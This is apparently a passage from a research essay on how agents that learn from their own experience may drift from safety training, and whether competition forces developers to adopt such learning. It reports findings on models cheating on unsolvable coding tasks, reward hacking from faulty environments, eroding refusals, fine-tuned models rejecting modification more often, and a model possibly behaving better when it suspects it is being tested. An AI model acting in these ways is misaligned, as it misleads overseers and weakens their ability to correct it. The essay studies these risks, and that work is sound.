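These results fit premise 3, but the agent's own judgement may not fully explain them. *SEABench* (2026) notes earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Some of the loss in the Absolute Zero models may therefore come from further training, regardless of who chose the tasks. Similarly, the coding agent was compared with an agent that had no memory, so the amount of coding advice in its prompt may have mattered more than the particular lessons it chose. To isolate the agent's judgement,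 researchers would have to compare self-chosen lessons with an equal number chosen by people. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) partly explains the effect by tracing the loss of safety to experience focused on carrying out tasks, which an agent can draw on even when it should refuse.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents that control their own instructions don't always drift. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). Each model could draft a new prompt, test it in conversations, and either adopt it or declare itself finished. Each did three runs under each of three conditions, 54 runs in all: with no goal, with the goal of making itself happier, and with the goal of making itself better in whatever sense it chose.

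Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and survived a run with more than 100 rewrites. The models differed mainly in when they stopped. Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rewrites, whereas GPT-4o stopped in only 11 percent of its runs and otherwise kept adding material. These results are some evidence against rapid drift, but the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The weights also stayed fixed, so the same model wrote every draft and could restore its usual values each time. An agent that trains on its drafts would lose that safeguard because its weights would change.

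A few lines about values can change what an agent makes. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve programs for six tasks, such as packing circles into a square, over 15 sessions. Its instructions contained either one of four short value statements, based on a psychological theory of human values, or none. They ran each version ten times per task. Pooled over the tasks, a run with the "openness" statement, which favours bold changes, would beat a run with no value statement about 69 percent of the time, ignoring ties. For the "conservation" statement, the figure was about 37 percent. Irrelevant text of similar length made no clear difference. The value statements also affected which algorithms the agent chose.

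A score leaves many decisions open, and these results show that an agent's values can guide them. When the agent could revise its values, the differences in performance narrowed, with the best value statements doing worse and the worst doing better. This may be because the agent revises any starting text towards the model's own preferences. If so, the agent used its influence over its values to become more like its usual self.

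A model's beliefs about itself may also affect which changes it would accept. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on statements describing what they are changed their stated preferences about modification, replacement and the design of their successors, even when the statements contained no goals or preferences. Some fine-tuned versions rejected modifications more often than the original models had. The models made these choices in written scenarios, with no tools or access to their own weights. But an agent that writes reflections about itself and trains on them could produce such statements by accident.

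### Dispositions that last

If self-directed learning moves an agent towards what its judgement favours, a developer could try to instil good judgement first and make it durable. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested part of this idea at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They wrote conversations that called for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in settings such as medicine, law and engineering. They devoted 5 percent of one model's reinforcement learning to these conversations and rewarded it for showing the traits. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of compute on ordinary training alone.

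The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Another model, which practised the traits only in conversations about health, improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it was much less likely to cheat on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The gains disappeared when the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, so the gains came from what the researchers rewarded and not from the topics.

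The trait training also made models more resistant to harmful instructions and harmful fine-tuning. On five health tests, an instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. An instruction to be careful and helpful improved both models about equally, so the training hadn't simply made the model ignore instructions. After fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, a model without the trait training lost 0.36 points on a general test of misalignment, while the trait-trained model lost 0.08.

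That last comparison is harder to interpret than the others because the model that lost more had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have protected it just as well. Neither kind of pressure resembles months of an agent choosing its own lessons. Still, the results count against the idea that any later learning easily erases an agent's values. They also show good behaviour spreading from one domain to others, as earlier researchers had found for bad behaviour. An agent with such traits might approve fewer of the sessions in which it skipped the tests, and the arithmetic of premise 3 would then favour its developer.

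### Keeping the changes small and readable

Developers can also limit what an agent's judgement can change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends updates that are bounded, so that an agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and legible, so that people can read what it has learned. A memory file can satisfy both conditions. If an agent records in the file that refunds earn good ratings, somebody can find that sentence and delete it. These safeguards matter more when many copies of an agent share one memory, because one copy's conclusion then guides all of them.

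Weights are harder to inspect and repair. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that no barrier separates the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests from those that make it capable. In its hypothetical example, a coding assistant keeps learning from its users. Some users object to its refusals, most of them for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns to give way even though nobody set out to attack it. The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift before someone retests it, logging what it learns, and separating stable parts of the system from parts that adapt, but says that none of these proposals is fully developed.

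Readable changes can still do harm that nobody notices. Shao and colleagues used software to improve an agent's procedure for writing code. Under the new procedure, the agent wrote three answers and combined them or chose the best, and a reviewer reading it line by line would have found nothing to delete. But the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because it favoured more detailed answers in the selection step, and working malicious code is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

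Reflecting on its values may help keep an agent aligned. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants its models to have, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine those values and find that it endorses them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* interprets this to mean that Anthropic expects values to be sturdier after such reflection. According to the essay, some revision of values will probably be desirable and even necessary, since an agent that can't revise them may handle new situations badly. An agent that remembers its past actions well could also explain them better, if it is honest, and a developer who sees it misjudge a new situation could retrain it soon afterwards.

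The constitution also asks Claude to let Anthropic know if reflection leads it to disagree. People then see the agent's conclusions before those conclusions affect its parameters. The agent's arguments may persuade them, but they can decline to train on its conclusions. This breaks the link between premises 2 and 3 for the few conclusions that people have time to read. It doesn't cover the thousands of small approvals that nobody thinks of as judgements about values, such as accepting a session without tests as good work.

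## Whether competition makes such learning necessary

A developer worried about those small approvals could refuse to train on them, but it might fall behind if its rivals gain enough by using them.

A way of learning can be called necessary because no other method could reach a given ability, or because every other method costs too much for a developer to keep up with rivals. The first claim is almost always false. An agent with any chance of success will eventually succeed, and outcome-reward training can then reinforce what it did. At a pass rate of one in a trillion, however, this takes a trillion attempts on average, which is impractical. Only the second claim is therefore worth debating, and it is a matter of degree. Giving up a method that cuts costs by 5 percent would hardly affect a developer, while giving up one that cuts them by 99.9 percent might put it out of business. Under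 Hubinger's definition of training competitiveness, the answer also depends on how large a lead the developer has.

### Two arguments that rivals will force it

Silver and Sutton write that imitating people has not produced superhuman ability on many important tasks and probably can't. In their view, strong models have nearly used up the human text that could still improve them, and that text doesn't contain theorems and technologies nobody has found yet. Human ratings also limit an agent, because if an expert judges its plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results for a tutoring agent or measured strength for an agent that designs materials.

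This argument is against imitation and human ratings, but outcome-reward training needs neither when a program can check the answer. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof shows how much a system can learn from experience, but it leaves open whether agents need to learn from more than the final score.

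Silver and Sutton argue that developers of language models could neglect value functions because human raters took their place, and could neglect exploration because human text already suggested sensible actions. They expect both to return once agents work in streams of experience that last for months or years. An agent that pursues a goal for a year can't wait until the end of it for each lesson, so their argument here is about the time learning takes. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reported at about \$1 billion. This investment supports the premise that some developer will try the approach, but it doesn't show whether the attempt will succeed.

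Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about competition between "tool" AIs, which answer questions and leave the acting to people, and "agent" AIs, which act for themselves. A tool has to wait for its user. If a person's decisions take up half the time in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent, because an agent can choose what to learn from and some data are far more informative than others. For example, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs.

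Branwen adds a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and so behave as a tool. This assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof doesn't show how large the agent's advantage is, and a twofold advantage would have very different consequences from a thousandfold one. The argument also doesn't require the agent to do the choosing. A simple program can capture some of the benefit of adaptive choice by selecting tasks by pass rate, as many developers' programs already do. Branwen's case is much stronger against developers who want people to make every choice by hand, since those people would be as slow as the ones in the trading system.

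### What a developer could use instead

A developer can pay people to supply what the agent would otherwise have to discover. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), this is already the main way models improve. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example solutions, scoring rules and explanations of their reasoning. One job listing is for people who convert old documents into polished Word files. The companies that sell this data and reinforcement learning environments earn billions of dollars a year, and Patel expects tens of billions soon. During training with GRPO, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

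Larger models would still need far more data than people do. Patel calculates from a published scaling law that even giving a model infinitely many parameters would reduce the text it needs to predict equally well by only about a factor of ten. Patel estimates that models need thousands to millions of times more data than people.

A company that trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions can be, in Patel's words, "ludicrously inefficient" and still make money. But it could fall behind a rival that teaches the same skill for a tenth of the price, because the rival can charge less or teach ten skills for the same money. Competitive pressure may be weaker than this suggests, though. Patel says open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and attributes this to how easily a follower can train on a leader's outputs. A developer content to stay four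 months behind could copy the results of a method that it refuses to use itself.

Training in expert-built environments may also do little to improve a model at other kinds of work. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The group suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setup. It had only about a year of earlier data to compare with, so it could have missed an acceleration on WeirdML V2. If its explanation is right, though, a developer who relies on experts has to keep paying them for each new kind of work.

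Mid-training is a good substitute where suitable text exists. Otherwise, the developer must pay experts to write it or have a model write it. If a model writes and selects its own lessons, it is again judging itself, which the developer wanted to avoid.

The remaining substitute is more compute, but Ord found it a poor one in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which compares OpenAI's published curves for its early reasoning models. Letting a model write 100 times more text per problem raised its score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from about 20 to 80 percent. To get the same gain from longer training, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. As a rule of thumb, multiplying that compute by $x$ helps about as much as multiplying the text by $\sqrt{x}$.

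Developers accepted this exchange rate because they started with very little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining, so increasing it tenfold raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

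Bills of that size would be hard for anyone to pay. Anthropic spent almost \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that growth rate its spending doubles every six months, so in 18 months Anthropic would be buying eight times as much compute if prices stayed constant.

### How far behind a developer would fall

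A rough calculation turns these costs into time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one scale of ability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They estimated how much ability extra compute buys from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, and credited the rest of the progress to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. If a developer gives up a method and so has to spend $F$ times as much compute as its rival for the same ability, it needs

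$$D = 12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln 6}$$

months of ordinary algorithmic progress to make up the difference. For $F = 2$ this is 4.6 months, and for $F = 8$ it is 13.9.

Those figures apply if the method cuts the cost of all training. Most methods for learning from unrewarded experience affect only the reinforcement-learning stage, so the delay depends on that stage's share of the budget. The table gives the delay in months for a developer that needs two or eight times as much reinforcement learning as its rival but the same amount of other training.

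| Share of the rival's training compute spent on reinforcement learning | Needs 2 times as much | Needs 8 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 100% | 4.6 | 13.9 |

When reinforcement learning was 1 percent of the budget, forgoing an eightfold saving on it would have delayed a developer by two weeks. At the share that xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, the same decision would cause a ten-month delay. Competition can thus make a method necessary as reinforcement learning's share of the budget grows, even if the method never improves.

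The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Older work on pretraining found about threefold, which would lengthen the basic delays to 7.6 and 22.7 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for developers matching an ability that someone else has already reached. At 60-fold, the delays would shrink to 2 and 6 months. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that essay objects that most of this result comes from a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3.

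The formula also assumes that the developer's compute budget stays fixed while its algorithms improve. By Ho and colleagues' figures, ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms account for roughly 0.3. Needing twice the compute lowers ability by about 0.12 units, and needing eight times as much lowers it by about 0.35. A developer whose budget grew at the usual pace would make up those losses in 2.5 and 7.6 months, respectively. The ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of one another, so a leading developer could have given up a twofold saving and stayed in that group, but not an eightfold one.

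Another assumption is that the developer's algorithms keep improving as fast as its rivals' do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends partly on investment in compute. If that is right, a developer that trains inefficiently has less compute left for experiments and falls a little further behind with each new model. Faster progress across the industry, by contrast, would shorten the delays. AP (2026) reports an independent analysis which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If efficiency across the industry improved at twice the old pace, or 36-fold a year, the delays would halve, but the rival's product would still be better by the same amount.

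The most doubtful assumption is that a single number can describe the saving. Learning from unrewarded experience may save very little on tasks that an agent already passes one time in ten, but the saving could be a thousandfold on tasks that it passes one time in a million, which corresponds to a delay of almost four years. A developer without such methods might match its rivals on most work but be years behind on the longest tasks. How much that matters commercially depends on how much customers will pay for those tasks.

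### How far pretraining and outcome rewards have come

The success of current methods counts against all this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, attributes it to OpenAI's models alone. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic made the same turn to large-scale reinforcement learning later.

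The companies' own figures also show how much reinforcement learning can add. In December 2026, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores only 137. Scores for three successive Claude Sonnet models with equal losses rose from 130 to 140.5.

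Pretraining has kept improving too. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, both released in 2026, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has become the main source of growth in models' abilities. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside guess that it accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress, with the rest due to more compute and data.

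Anthropic also revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the company has confirmed that this includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them. Ord estimated that pretraining OpenAI's o3 took about $10^{25}$ operations, so Anthropic can't have made those models by adding thousands of times that much reinforcement learning. Ord's exchange rate holds for a fixed training recipe, and the recipes must have improved.

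Both sides can use this evidence. A sceptic can say that developers reached the frontier with pretraining, outcome rewards and steady engineering, which fits the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1. A supporter can answer that if better algorithms drive most progress, a developer that rules out a family of algorithms puts itself at a disadvantage where competition is fiercest. Outsiders can't settle the question for the leading closed models because they don't know whether the improved recipes already draw on unrewarded experience.

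The laboratories disclose more than they used to, but mostly about subjects other than this kind of learning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. None of these measurements shows whether its models learn from their failures, their own reflections or tasks they set themselves. Ord points out that OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from its best-known graphs of reinforcement learning.

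Even evaluators with access to a company's internal information can publish little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are indirect evidence that methods matter in the race, since a company would have little reason to hide details that were worthless to its rivals, but they don't show which methods matter.

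### Leaving little to the agent's judgement

A developer could use only the kinds of learning from unrewarded experience that leave least to the agent's judgement. The agent would learn to predict what its actions cause, programs would relabel its failures where they can determine what it achieved, people would write the tests for subgoals, and a critic would learn only from actual outcomes. The developer would not use written reflections, tasks the agent sets itself, or agents that edit their own training data.

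This restriction is probably a moderate handicap on ordinary tasks. In the Early Experience experiments, prediction matched or beat self-reflection for the largest model in five of eight environments, and fell well behind in only two. If the restriction doubled the reinforcement learning a developer needed, and its rivals used half their compute for that stage, the developer would fall 2.7 months behind. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because nobody has published the comparison at the scale of a leading model. The handicap would be greatest where an error report means little until somebody has interpreted it, as in the unfamiliar Manufactoria language.

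People could do some of the interpreting. If a developer pays readers \$100 an hour and each session takes 15 minutes to read, a million sessions would cost \$25 million, about 0.25% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in three months. A billion sessions would cost \$25 billion. A developer can therefore pay people to judge a large sample, but not everything its agents do. Branwen's point about slow people in fast systems applies to the rest.

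Relying on heavier outcome-reward training instead also has risks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that a mistake in the reward of even one can make a model behave worse and chase scores more. The company links some recently reported incidents to faulty environments. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan takes this as tentative evidence that intense reinforcement learning on a weak base is the riskier approach. The largest model's better score may partly reflect that it was also the most likely to suspect it was being tested.

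Silver and Sutton see both risks and benefits for safety when agents learn from long experience. Agents that act for months by themselves give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning as people do will be harder to understand. But an agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behavior, and its developer could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. Both benefits depend on a signal from people that the agent can't simply overrule.

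Some developers already accept delays for safety. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. By the formula above, a developer would lose six weeks if its training needed 23 percent more compute. Postponing a run is a somewhat smaller sacrifice than giving up a method, because the later run can use whatever the company learns in the meantime, whereas a developer that gives up a method goes without it in every run.

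Part of the competitive pressure comes from the absence of common rules, since no developer would lose ground to the others if all accepted the same restriction. The wrong rule, however, could increase that pressure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss, which developers would not pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push laboratories towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would then take a larger share of each budget, and a developer that declined to learn from unrewarded experience would face a longer delay, further down the table.
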